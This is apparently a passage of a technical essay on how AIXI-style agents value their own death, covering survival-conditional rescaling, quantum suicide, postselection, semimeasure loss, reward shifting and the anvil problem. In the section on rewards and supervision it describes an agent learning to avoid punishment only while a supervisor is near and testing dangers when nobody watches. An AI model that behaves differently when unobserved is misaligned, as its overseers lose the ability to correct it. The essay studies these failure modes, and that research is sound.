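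Suppose the agent watches a fair coin land. After heads it is safe, and after tails it has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next step. Under stepwise rescaling, heads keeps its probability of 50 per cent, because the agent is sure to see the coin land and so nothing needs rescaling yet. At the next step, the chance of survival after tails is rescaled from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. Under whole-run conditioning, the surviving histories have weights of 0.5 for heads and 0.005 for tails, so the probability of heads is 0.5 / 0.505, or about 99 per cent.

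The difference affects what the agent will accept. Here are the values of two bets on the coin, which pay at the end of the run if the agent is still there:

| | Stepwise rescaling | Whole-run conditioning | Unconditional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads pays 5, tails pays 1 | 3 | 4.96 | 2.505 |
| Heads pays 1, tails pays 5 | 3 | 1.04 | 0.525 |

An agent that conditions on the whole run would turn down a safe reward of 4 to take the bet that pays 5 on heads, because the danger removes most of the poor outcomes. An agent that rescales stepwise would turn down a safe reward of 2 to take the bet that pays 5 on tails, as if the danger did not exist. An agent that uses the unconditional value would take the safe reward in both cases.

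Probability theorists have a standard tool for whole-run conditioning, the Doob h-transform. Let h(x) be the chance of surviving the rest of the run from state x, and p(x, y) the original probability of moving from x to y. The transform replaces p(x, y) with

p(x, y) · h(y) / h(x)

For the coin, h is 1 after heads, 0.01 after tails and 0.505 before the toss, so the new probability of heads is 0.5 × 1 / 0.505, the same 99 per cent. The factor h(y) lets a danger later in the run reduce the probability of the move that leads to it. *Markov Chains from Descent Operators on Combinatorial Hopf Algebras* (2016) contrasts the transform with scaling each row of the table of transition probabilities separately, which is stepwise rescaling because each row lists the moves from one state.

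The transform also helps with runs that have no end, where the chance of surviving forever may be zero. *Finite-State Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains Conditioned to Survive* (2026) studies processes whose transition probabilities change over time. It conditions on survival up to a distant time and proves that the probabilities for any fixed stretch at the start converge as that time moves further away. These limiting probabilities describe a survivor's early history even when nobody survives forever.

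Both methods sometimes favour the same bad action. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives, so an agent that takes it ten times in a row has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 has an unconditional value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. If the agent rescales at every step, the values become 1 and 2, and it prefers action 2. Conditioning on survival to some distant step gives the same preference, because the risk is the same at every step and unrelated to the reward.

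Stepwise rescaling is also odd because its answer depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose the agent learns how the coin landed only after the danger has passed. The possible percepts then have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, and rescaling them gives heads 99 per cent, although neither the coin nor the danger has changed. In the lottery, the device is attractive to a stepwise agent because it acts before the agent observes a loss. If it acted one step later, the agent would already have received the losing percept and its reward of 0.1, and the lottery would be worth 0.109 again. An agent with a faster clock could therefore value the same lottery differently. Tegmark's condition that death must come before awareness of the outcome plays the same role in the human version of the argument.

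Lions's problem uses a third scheme, which averages the cost at each moment over the paths that have survived until then. Under this scheme, the tails branch would make up half of the average just after the toss and about 1 per cent from the next step on. A designer who uses "expected reward given survival" therefore also has to specify the time up to which survival counts and the points at which the agent rescales.

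### Plans the agent will not carry out

Stepwise rescaling at least gives the agent stable plans, because the agent treats death as impossible at every later step and still does so when it gets there. But an agent that uses whole-run conditioning can make the best plan by its own standard and then prefer to abandon it, even though it has learned nothing new. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

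Nutz and Zhang show this with a small example. The agent can stop at any of three times and collect the current payoff, which is 2 at the start. After one step, the payoff is either 10 or 3, with equal probability. If the agent waits when the payoff is 10, it can expect only 3. If it waits when the payoff is 3, it receives 2 half the time and dies the other half.

The best plan is to stop after a move up and wait after a move down. The agent then collects 10 with probability 1/2, collects 2 with probability 1/4 and dies with probability 1/4, so the plan's value is

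(1/2 × 10 + 1/4 × 2) / (3/4) = 22/3 ≈ 7.3

Stopping in both cases is worth only (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5. Waiting after a move down exchanges a certain 3 for a payoff of 2 and a one in two chance of death. But the deaths reduce that branch's share of the survivors from a half to a third, so a larger share of them collects 10.

Now suppose the move is down. The agent conditions on survival from this point and compares 3 for stopping with 2 for waiting, so it stops. At the start, the chance of being destroyed after a down move raised the average among survivors by giving more weight to the 10 from an up move. Now that the 10 is no longer possible, the risk of destruction can't raise the average in this way. The unconditional value favours stopping at both times. At the start, the plan that involves waiting is worth 5.5 against 6.5 for the plan that involves stopping, and after a move down, waiting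 is worth 1 against 3 for stopping.

The same thing happens in the lottery if the agent sees the result. An agent that has seen that it lost can gain nothing from the device, and if the device is certain to work, the conditional rule assigns no value at all to using it. So the scheme depends on the device acting automatically, outside the agent's control.

Following the economist Robert Strotz, Nutz and Zhang ask what an agent does if it foresees that it will change its mind. Strotz's "sophisticated" agent treats its future selves as other decision-makers and chooses only plans that they will carry out. In the example it stops after either move and gets 6.5, which by its initial standard is 5/6 less than it could have had. If it could set up a mechanism at the start that would force it to wait after a move down, and that it could not later switch off, it would give up some of that difference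 to do so. When there is no final step, foresight may not determine what the agent does. Nutz and Zhang give cases with several stable policies, and one in which the situation is the same at every step but every stable policy changes over time.

The change of mind can also go towards greater danger. In a construction by Baier and colleagues, a coin sends the agent either to a safe branch with a fixed reward *r* or to a branch in which it can play a series of rounds. Each round adds 1 to its winnings with probability one half and otherwise ends in failure, which one can read as death. The agent may leave after any round and keep what it has won. If it plans *n* rounds, its survival-conditional value at the start is

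r + (n − r) / (2ⁿ + 1)

which is largest at n = r + 2. With a safe reward of 10, the agent plans to play 12 rounds if the coin goes against it, with a 1 in 4,096 chance of living through them. This brings the value to just over 10, compared with 5 if it planned to leave at once. The right number of rounds depends on the reward in the safe branch, which an agent in the other branch can no longer reach.

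Once in that branch, an agent that conditions again on its survival values *n* rounds at *n*. One more round always looks better to it, so there is no best time to leave. Whatever the safe branch contains, the unconditional value of *n* rounds in the risky branch is n/2ⁿ, which is 1/2 for one or two rounds and falls with each further round.

These dependencies make good plans harder to compute. For ordinary expected reward, an agent that is sure to reach its goal can find the best policy with a linear program, and that policy needs no memory of earlier steps, whereas the agent in the construction above has to count its rounds. Baier and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the best conditional value exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

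### Self-destruction as a search method

Hard computation also provides the most extreme example of what an agent following the conditional rule would expect to gain. For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The prime factors of a large number, for example, are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them together. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

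Suppose exactly one string of *n* bits is the right answer. Trying each string in turn takes about 2ⁿ/2 attempts on average. An agent could instead guess once at random, have the guess checked, and arrange for its hardware to survive only if the guess is right. The surviving weight is then 2^(−n). If the answer is worth 1, this method has a survival-conditional value of 1 for every *n* but an unconditional value of 2^(−n), which is about one in a trillion when *n* is 40.

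*Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (Baumann and Rolandi, 2026), a joke paper dated 1 April, presents this as a quantum algorithm. A wrong guess destroys every observer in the universe, so nobody is left to record the failures, and the remaining observers agree that hard problems have become easy. The paper correctly concludes that the exponential growth has only moved "from runtime to body count", since one branch survives for every 2ⁿ − 1 that do not. Kaufman's comparison also applies, because a single guess without any destruction has the same 2^(−n) chance of being right, and an agent that guesses wrong and survives can guess again.

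The method needs an adjustment for problems with no answer, because every guess would be fatal and the conditional value would be undefined. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supplies one in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. With probability 2^(−2n), the procedure makes no guess and does no harm. If an answer exists, the survivors who found it outweigh those who made no guess by about 2ⁿ to 1. So a survivor who made no guess can be almost certain that there was no answer.

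Aaronson calls such schemes "anthropic computing", a term that covers every case where a computer's output can affect how likely its user is to exist. Its formal counterpart is postselection, the power to discard all runs of a computation in which a given event does not occur. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* (Denef and Douglas, 2006) explains that a computer with this power works with conditional probabilities, while an ordinary one must work with absolute probabilities. The two value formulas differ in the same way.

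Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*, identifies exactly which yes-or-no problems a quantum computer could solve in polynomial time with postselection. He calls this class PostBQP. The chosen event must have some chance of occurring, however small, and when it occurs the answer must be right with probability at least 2/3. Aaronson proves that PostBQP equals PP, an older class of problems for which some polynomial-time randomised machine answers yes with probability at least 1/2 exactly when yes is correct. A typical PP problem is deciding whether most of the possible settings of a formula's variables make it true. That seems harder than finding one setting that works, because with n variables the majority may depend on a single setting out of 2ⁿ, which no reasonable number of random samples would reveal.

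The proof takes about a page. Let *s* be the number of settings that make the formula true. The quantum computer evaluates the formula on all 2ⁿ settings in superposition, and a first postselection leaves one quantum bit whose amplitudes for 0 and 1 are in the ratio 2ⁿ − s to s. When *s* is close to half of 2ⁿ, the amplitudes are too similar for a measurement to show which is larger. A second postselection magnifies the difference by an adjustable factor, and the algorithm tries every power of two from 2^(−n) to 2ⁿ. One of these factors brings the bit close to a particular superposition, which measurement can detect, exactly when *s* is less than half of 2ⁿ.

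With postselection, an ordinary computer that uses random numbers instead of quantum states can efficiently solve a class of problems called BPP_path. This class also contains every problem in NP, though Aaronson describes its exact power as unknown. So the promised easy search, like the lottery, does not depend on quantum mechanics.

The equality with PP indicates how much an agent assumes when it rescales. Aaronson shows that quantum computers would have the power of postselection if physics were slightly different, for instance if probabilities were the fourth power of an amplitude's magnitude instead of the square. He suggests that anyone who finds such power extravagant might take this as part of an explanation of why quantum mechanics has its rules. An agent that ranks its actions by survival-conditional value plans as if it had this power, although rescaling does not increase the weight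 of its successful runs.

It would also need impossibly reliable equipment. Aaronson points out that postselection can magnify any nonzero probability of error without limit, which is why his results do not extend to a chain of postselected computations in which each depends on the previous answer. The lottery device could fail in at most 0.09 per cent of losses. In a search for a 40-bit answer, if the device failed to kill the agent after one in every million wrong guesses, about 1.1 million survivors would have a wrong answer for every one with the right answer.

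## How AIXI treats its own death

AIXI's formula sums over the possible next percepts and never divides by the chance of survival. If death means that no percept arrives, death takes up some of the probability but adds nothing to the sum. Standard AIXI therefore ranks its actions by their unconditional value and gives death a value of zero, so the 2011 remark that anticipation leads it to quantum suicide does not follow from the standard formula. But a designer can cause the same behaviour by shifting the rewards below zero or by rescaling the probabilities, and both look like harmless changes of convention.

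### Probabilities that sum to less than one

An ordinary probability distribution over sequences passes on all its probability at every step. If a sequence starts with 01 with probability 0.4, the probabilities that it starts with 010 and with 011 also sum to 0.4. A semimeasure ν may lose some probability on the way. It only has to satisfy

ν(x) ≥ Σ_y ν(xy)

for every string *x*, where *xy* is *x* followed by the symbol *y*. For an agent with history *h* that takes action *a*, the semimeasure loss is the part of the next step's probability that goes to no percept:

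L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains how semimeasures arise from programs that receive coin flips as input. Suppose a program reads two flips. It prints 0 after two heads, prints 1 after one head and one tail, and loops forever without printing anything after two tails. The probability that its output starts with 0 is 1/4, and the probability that it starts with 1 is 1/2. The missing 1/4 is the loss.

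AIXI's mixture includes programs like this because, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can determine which programs compute full probability distributions. A program that has stopped printing symbols may be stuck, or it may still be calculating the next one. Telling these cases apart in general would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Solomonoff's mixture includes every program, so its probabilities can be estimated without working out which programs stop. A procedure can run all the programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight as soon as it prints the right symbols, and its estimates approach the mixture's probabilities from below. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also considers a version of the mixture that excludes the programs that stop. For at least some universal machines, no algorithm can produce a series of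 guesses that converges to that version's probabilities.

The mixture's loss is the sum of its candidates' losses, each multiplied by that candidate's current weight. If a candidate with weight 0.8 loses no probability at the next step and one with weight 0.2 loses half of its probability, the mixture's loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They do so because the theory defines an agent as a function that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If the environment returns no percept, the function has no input and the interaction stops. This interpretation can represent any sequence of death probabilities, since there is always a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

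A more familiar way to model death is as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept at every step, whatever it does. The designer has to choose a reward for that percept. If the reward is zero, this model is equivalent to treating death as lost probability. To prove this, we can take an environment that loses probability and add a new percept, "dead", with a reward of 0. The new percept gets exactly the probability that was missing at each step and repeats forever once it has appeared, so the probabilities sum to one. Histories without the new percept keep the same probabilities and rewards, and in the other histories every step from its first appearance onward contributes a reward of 0. The value of every policy is unchanged, so the agent acts the same way in both environments.

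For example, if an action gives a reward of 6 with probability 0.7 and otherwise kills the agent, its value for that step is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 in the first model and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2 in the second. AIXI behaves as if the reward for death were zero, although its definition doesn't include such a number. It can also respond to danger without an explicit representation of death that its designers could inspect.

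### Moving the zero

The choice of reward scale matters because death implicitly gives a reward of 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter show this for an agent that knows its true environment, so the result doesn't depend on learning. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0. If no reward is negative and some other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so the agent avoids the deadly action. If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves a chance of another percept has a value below 0, so the agent chooses certain death. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

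A designer can normally add a constant to every reward without changing what the agent does, because when every run lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Leike and Hutter note that this holds when the environment is a proper probability measure. When runs can end early, the constant adds more to the value of policies that keep the agent alive.

The effect is easy to calculate in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, where always choosing the safe action 1 has a value of 1, and always choosing action 2, which gives twice the reward but ends the run half the time, has a value of 2/3. Adding a constant *c* to both rewards changes these values to 1 + *c* and (2 + *c*)/3. The constant adds less to the second value because an agent that always chooses action 2 can expect only 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 as much discounted time in which to receive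 it. If *c* is below −1/2, the deadly action has the higher value. For instance, subtracting 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, and values of 0.4 and about 0.47.

Both rewards in that last case are still positive, so positive rewards don't make an agent cautious in general. The theorem about self-preservation covers only certain and immediate death. An agent with positive rewards will risk death if the reward is high enough, and in the original perilous environment it would accept an even chance of death at every step if action 2 gave a reward greater than 3. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, however, doesn't change the agent's choices, because zero stays zero.

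Martin, Everitt and Hutter suggest that a designer could use negative rewards as a safeguard, to give an agent an incentive to destroy itself once it is competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

### Dividing the risk away

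Solomonoff normalisation removes the loss by rescaling the percept probabilities at every step so that they sum to 1. For the program that reads two coin flips, 1/4 and 1/2 become 1/3 and 2/3, which keeps their ratio the same and leaves no missing quarter.

In the perilous environment, normalisation raises the probability of the only percept that can follow action 2 from 1/2 to 1. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 from 2/3 to 2, so AIXI takes the deadly action, which it avoids under the standard formula.

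An agent that is unsure which environment it is in can normalise the whole mixture or each candidate separately, and the results differ. Suppose two candidates have equal weight. Under the first, an action pays 2 for certain. Under the second, it pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise kills the agent. For a single step, the action has these values:

| Treatment of the loss | Calculation | Value |
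|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 | 1.5 |
| Mixture normalised | 1.5 / 0.55 | about 2.7 |
| Each candidate normalised | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 | 6 |

Normalising the mixture limits the deadly candidate's influence on the result to one eleventh, because that candidate supplies only 0.05 of the 0.55 probability of receiving a percept. But the agent would still turn down a safe reward of 2.5 for an action with a 45 per cent risk of death and an unnormalised value of 1.5.

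Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an unlimited future has the opposite fault, because it counts rewards only in histories that never end. It computes the expected reward up to some step *m*, using only the histories that last that long, and then lets *m* grow without limit. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives a tiny reward once and then zero reward forever. Under this definition, AIXI prefers the tiny reward, because the larger one belongs to a history that ends.

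This definition conditions on surviving forever in the sense that no other history contributes. It does not divide by the probability of surviving, however, so deaths lower the value instead of dropping out of the average. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the difference: under one definition, an agent that dies after two steps gets no credit for the rewards of those steps, while under the other it does. The definitions coincide if the environment is a proper measure. In the perilous environment, they compare with normalisation as follows:

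| What counts | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward received before the end | 1 | 2/3 |
| Only rewards in histories that never end | 1 | 0 |
| Every reward, after normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The zero would remain however large the reward for action 2, since the chance of surviving that action at every step forever is zero. Leike and Hutter recommend counting every reward the agent receives, because an algorithm can then approximate an almost optimal agent with an unlimited future. They explicitly decline to debate whether it is reasonable to think that an environment might end. The equivalence between missing probability and a death state with zero reward also uses this way of counting.

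Normalisation makes the probabilities harder to approximate. An algorithm can approach those of Solomonoff's original mixture from below, but its estimates for the normalised mixture may be too high or too low before they eventually converge. This matters less to an agent than it might seem, because algorithms can approximate the probability of the next symbol given the past only in this weaker way, with or without normalisation.

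### What survivors learn

An agent can also come to disregard a danger by surviving it, without normalising anything. A risky environment has a normalised version that produces percepts in the same proportions but never ends. AIXI's class of candidate environments is so large that, if the risky environment is computable, the class will normally contain both.

The risky environment and its twin differ only in the probability they lose. If a step carries a risk L, each percept's probability under the risky environment is 1 − L times its probability under the twin. So each time the agent survives such a step, the ratio of the risky environment's weight to the twin's is multiplied by 1 − L. The ratio stays the same after a step without risk, and it can never rise. Only the agent's death would favour the risky environment over its twin, and the agent learns nothing from its own death.

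Suppose AIXI starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, a 10 per cent risk of death at every step and no risk at all. After *n* survived steps, the risky hypothesis has weight 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1):

| Steps survived | Weight of the risky hypothesis | Estimated risk at the next step | Chance of surviving this long if the risk is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% | 59% |
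| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the risk is real, an agent that has survived 20 steps underestimates it by a factor of about nine, and surviving more steps would make the agent more confident that it is safe.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter attribute this to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can observe anything. But the update itself is correct. If 1,000 agents start in each kind of environment, about 122 of those in the risky one and all 1,000 in the safe one are alive after 20 steps. About 11 per cent of the survivors are then in the risky environment, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. That probability is accurate on average across both groups, but far too low for the 122 who are at risk.

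AIXI wouldn't normally give the two environments equal initial weights, because those weights depend on program length. If the safe twin took 10 more bits to describe, the risky environment would start with 1,024 times its weight, and the weights would become equal after about 66 survived steps. If the risk is real, the chance of surviving that many steps is about 1 in 1,000.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter also prove that on the course of action AIXI actually follows, its estimate of the risk at the next step tends to zero, whether the environment is safe or not. For a risky environment, they add up the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin. The expected total can't exceed ln 2 · K(μ_norm), where μ_norm is the twin and K is the length of its shortest program. Since the total is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero. The twin loses no probability,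 so the probability AIXI loses, which is its estimate of the risk, must shrink towards zero too.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is computable, that its twin is among the candidates, and that the agent uses Solomonoff's weights. It also concerns a limit that few agents could approach, since an agent with a constant 10 per cent risk of death at each step has zero probability of surviving forever. The table doesn't depend on the limit, and its estimate is already far too low after 20 steps.

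This learned confidence is different from normalisation. Suppose an agent on the last step of its run can choose between a protected action that gives a reward of 9.7 and an exposed one that gives 10 if the agent survives. The true risk of the exposed action is 10 per cent, so an agent that knows this values it at 9 and chooses protection. AIXI, starting with equal weights and no experience, estimates the risk at 5 per cent, values the exposed action at 9.5 and also chooses protection. After surviving 20 steps, it values the exposed action at about 9.9 and takes it. An agent that knows the risk but normalises it away values the exposed action at 10 and takes it from the beginning.

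After 20 steps, an engineer who watched only their choices could not tell the learner from the agent that normalises. But the learner would give the risky hypothesis more weight again if it saw machines like itself break down in the same conditions and that hypothesis predicted the breakdowns better than its rivals did. The agent that normalises already gives the danger its full probability and then divides it out, so no evidence about the size of the risk can make it rate the exposed action lower.

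### The agent that never jumps

AIXI's growing confidence applies only to the actions it takes. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives another example, in which an agent stands at the edge of a cliff. It can stay where it is, which is safe and returns a percept, or jump, which is certain to kill it and returns nothing. If rewards are positive, an agent that takes the danger seriously never jumps.

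As long as the agent stays where it is, the true environment loses no probability. The environment with the deadly cliff and one with a harmless cliff predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. After a million steps the agent is nearly certain that it will survive the next one, because it expects to stay where it is, but it thinks jumping is as dangerous as it did at the start. Martin, Everitt and Hutter say in summary that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

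The agent's belief that the cliff is fatal depends entirely on its initial weights, so a mistaken belief of this kind would last just as long. If those weights wrongly favoured environments in which some harmless and profitable action was fatal, the agent might never try the action and so never learn that it was safe. A danger that kills one time in ten is in some ways worse than the cliff, since an agent may take the risk, survive and become more willing to take it again. Normalisation cannot be applied to the cliff, because certain death leaves no probability to rescale.

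### Loss as ignorance

All of this depends on interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. Probability is lost because some programs stop producing output, which can happen for reasons unrelated to any threat to the agent's hardware. Conversely, a program might predict that a crash would leave the agent with a blank camera image at every later step, and that prediction would lose no probability.

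They propose that one can equally well treat the loss as ignorance. On this reading, a program that goes silent has stopped making predictions, but the world it was predicting continues. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, known in imprecise probability as a credal set. The set includes every way of distributing the missing probability among continuations of the history. For the program that reads two coin flips, the probability of 0 could be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and the probability of 1 anything from 1/2 to 3/4. Solomonoff normalisation selects the distribution that gives 0 a probability of 1/3 and 1 a probability of 2/3.

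An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for choosing between actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value. For a payoff *f* that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

that is, the area under the curve that shows how probable it is that the payoff reaches each level *b*. Suppose a 0 from the coin-flip program pays 4 and a 1 pays 8. The payoff is sure to be at least 4, because every continuation pays that much, and it reaches 8 with a guaranteed probability of 1/2. The integral is 4 × 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 6. This is the expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set, which assigns the whole missing quarter to the 0. For comparison, normalisation gives about 6.7, and treating the missing quarter as death gives 5.

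The Choquet integral makes the agent plan for the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and 0 is among the possible rewards, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, just as in the death state. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the integral then equals the standard value, which counts every reward until the end. Standard AIXI could therefore be described either as an agent that expects to die with some probability or as one that has no prediction for part of the future and plans for the worst, since both would make the same choices.

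The two readings give different values when 0 is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst outcome after a program goes silent is a reward of 1 at every step. The value of always choosing action 2 then rises from 2/3 to 4/3, which is more than the 1 from action 1. The pessimistic agent therefore chooses action 2, which would kill it on the other reading. If the designer added 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value of action 2 would fall back to 2/3 and the agent would choose action 1, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

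The integral removes the sensitivity to a shift in the rewards, because adding a constant to every reward also moves the worst continuation by that constant and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. With rewards between −1 and 0, an action after which every program goes silent is worth as much as a reward of −1 forever, so the agent has no reason to seek it out. If an algorithm can approach a non-negative, continuous utility from below, an algorithm can also approach the value of the integral from below. The standard value can lose this property when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter caution that this doesn't directly improve on the known approximations to AIXI.

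Wyeth and Hutter concede that reading the loss as ignorance doesn't by itself justify the agent's pessimism, and they suggest looking for a normalisation with a better philosophical basis. Some caution seems reasonable, since an agent can't steer towards good results in a part of the future it can't predict. But that is a reason to expect ordinary results there, which may be far better than the worst ones.

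Neither reading determines the utility of death. If the loss is read as a chance of death, it is the probability that the history stops at a given point, and the designer has to assign a utility to each history that stops. The usual choice is the sum of the rewards received so far, but subtracting 100 for an early end would be just as consistent with the mathematics. If the loss is read as ignorance, the formula contains no histories that stop, so it doesn't define a utility for them. The Choquet integral assigns the lost probability the utility of the worst continuation, which rules out some preferences that a designer might want. For example, an agent might prefer to stop existing rather than receive −1 at every step forever. A designer can give it that preference by assigning a utility to the history that stops, but the Choquet integral would treat the two outcomes as equally bad.

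## Other reasons an agent may damage its own hardware

A robot smashing its own computer doesn't prove that it ranked its actions by survival-conditional value. It may not have known that the blow would stop it. It may have expected only negative rewards and preferred to receive none. Or its training may have been too short for it to find a better action. Each of these faults needs a different repair, which may not fix the others.

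### The anvil problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic", because the theory treats the agent as made of different stuff from the world it reasons about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. The anvil problem is that an agent built this way might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. The 2011 joke about mining claws was also about this separation between the agent and the world.

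AIXI's formula leaves out the possibility that hardware damage will change how the agent chooses its actions. The omission is in the term V(h, a, e), the largest reward the agent expects to collect after its next percept. AIXI calculates this term as if the same formula, applied to the complete history, will choose every later action. A candidate environment may stop returning percepts, return blank ones or ignore the agent's actions, but none contains the computer that evaluates the formula, so none can describe an event that makes the evaluation go wrong.

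Suppose an agent can hold a magnet to its memory before choosing between two buttons, which give rewards of 6 and 1. The damaged agent will press one at random, for an average reward of 3.5. AIXI expects 6 because it assumes that it will still pick the better button. It could correctly expect 3.5 by modelling an environment in which the magnet makes the buttons unreliable, but that model would be wrong, because the magnet actually damages the agent's ability to choose between them.

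Rob Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, presents the case against AIXI as a dialogue between Rob, who gives Bensinger's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can at least predict an end to its percepts. Rob answers that a halting program is longer than one that outputs the same percepts and then continues, and AIXI has never observed a halt that would justify the extra length. He asks the reader to imagine getting strange burns and cuts from a toaster one morning, and then to estimate the probability that making toast will end the universe.

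Cole Wyeth pointed out in a comment on the post that AIXI doesn't need special halting programs, because one of the looping programs already in its mixture could be the most plausible hypothesis in some situations. The dispute is largely about how much weight such hypotheses get. Bensinger had similarly conceded to another commenter that AIXI can simulate reasoners who understand its hardware, but he doubted that hypotheses of this kind would get a reasonable prior probability.

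Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 100 if it leaves its dirty camera alone. It thinks that smashing the camera's housing will clear the view and raise the total to 101, but the housing also contains its computer. If the hypothesis that its percepts will end needs 10 more bits than the hypothesis that they will continue, the agent gives the first a probability of 1/1,025. Smashing the housing then has an expected reward of about 100.9, so the agent does it. The agent counts its death as zero reward, as standard AIXI does, but gives it far too little probability.

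Nobody has calculated the difference in length. One commenter argued that the fatal hypothesis might have the shorter program, because a program that follows ordinary physics would need an exception to keep producing percepts after the computer was destroyed. Another replied that every program must single out that computer anyway, since it has to specify which part of the world supplies the percepts. The percepts it predicts after the blow then depend on how it reads that part. A rule such as "report the voltage on this wire" would still return something from a broken machine, probably a constant. If that constant meant a reward of zero, AIXI would avoid the anvil even though it predicted that its percepts would continue.

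### Whether rewards or experience could teach caution

Xia's main reply is that the agent only has to avoid death, not understand it. A supervisor could lower the reward a little whenever the agent starts to lift the anvil, and a little more as the anvil gets higher. The supervisor could also make small, reversible changes to the hardware, such as putting a magnet next to a fuse so that one arm slows down. The agent would learn which physical changes go with which effects, and could generalise to more serious ones.

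Bensinger's character Rob has three objections. The agent learns to predict what its supervisors consider dangerous, so it has no reason to avoid a danger they won't notice. It also learns to fear small, temporary punishments, which may not outweigh a large reward it imagines at the bottom of a cliff. And it can observe that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, which gives it a reason to test the cliff's edge when nobody is there.

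The size of the punishment is also a problem. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 100 if it stays away from the cliff, and thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of finding 600 at the bottom and otherwise nothing. With a punishment of 5 for approaching the edge, jumping is worth 0.2 × 600 − 5 = 115, so the agent still jumps. A punishment of more than 20 would deter it, but an agent certain of finding the 600 would need a punishment of more than 500. Bensinger concludes that the punishment may have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still collect, and that fear of it might then dominate everything the agent does.

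Some of this applies to any agent that learns from a supervisor's button. An agent with a perfect model of its body would also notice when the supervisor had left, but it would have another reason to stay away from the edge. An agent that relies on the button alone can learn about each kind of danger only from an experience it survives. Rob's example is an agent that rescues climbers. It can't avoid every cliff, and it may not survive its first wrong step.

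Hutter is less worried, according to Wyeth, who roughly summarized their conversations in the comments. Hutter expects the agent to see its own actions through its camera, as people see their hand when they write, and to build a model of its hardware from what it sees. The model might leave out the part that produces and stores the actions. Another commenter said that children also need supervision to survive, and that without it this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed his own. Bensinger agreed that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a concept of death but eventually acquires one. Neither side has proved what AIXI would learn.

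### Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

A natural fix is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. In Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI", Solomonoff's distribution covers the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent looks for one explanation of both. It therefore treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail in a very simple environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and the environment returns that number as the reward. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never converges to this copying rule. However long the agent runs, some later predictions still fall short of certainty by at least a fixed margin, so the probability the model gives to the complete series of correct percepts shrinks to zero. Standard AIXI avoids this failure because the copying rule is one of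 the candidate environments in its mixture. The rule predicts every percept with certainty, so the probability the mixture gives to the series can't fall below the rule's initial weight.

Solomonoff normalisation partly repairs the joint model. The repaired model learns to predict every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the agent does, as long as the percepts never stop. Whether it can learn environments with random percepts is an open question. But an agent that planned with the repaired model would ignore lethal risks, as normalised AIXI does in the perilous environment, so solving one part of the boundary problem can bring back the quantum suicide mechanism.

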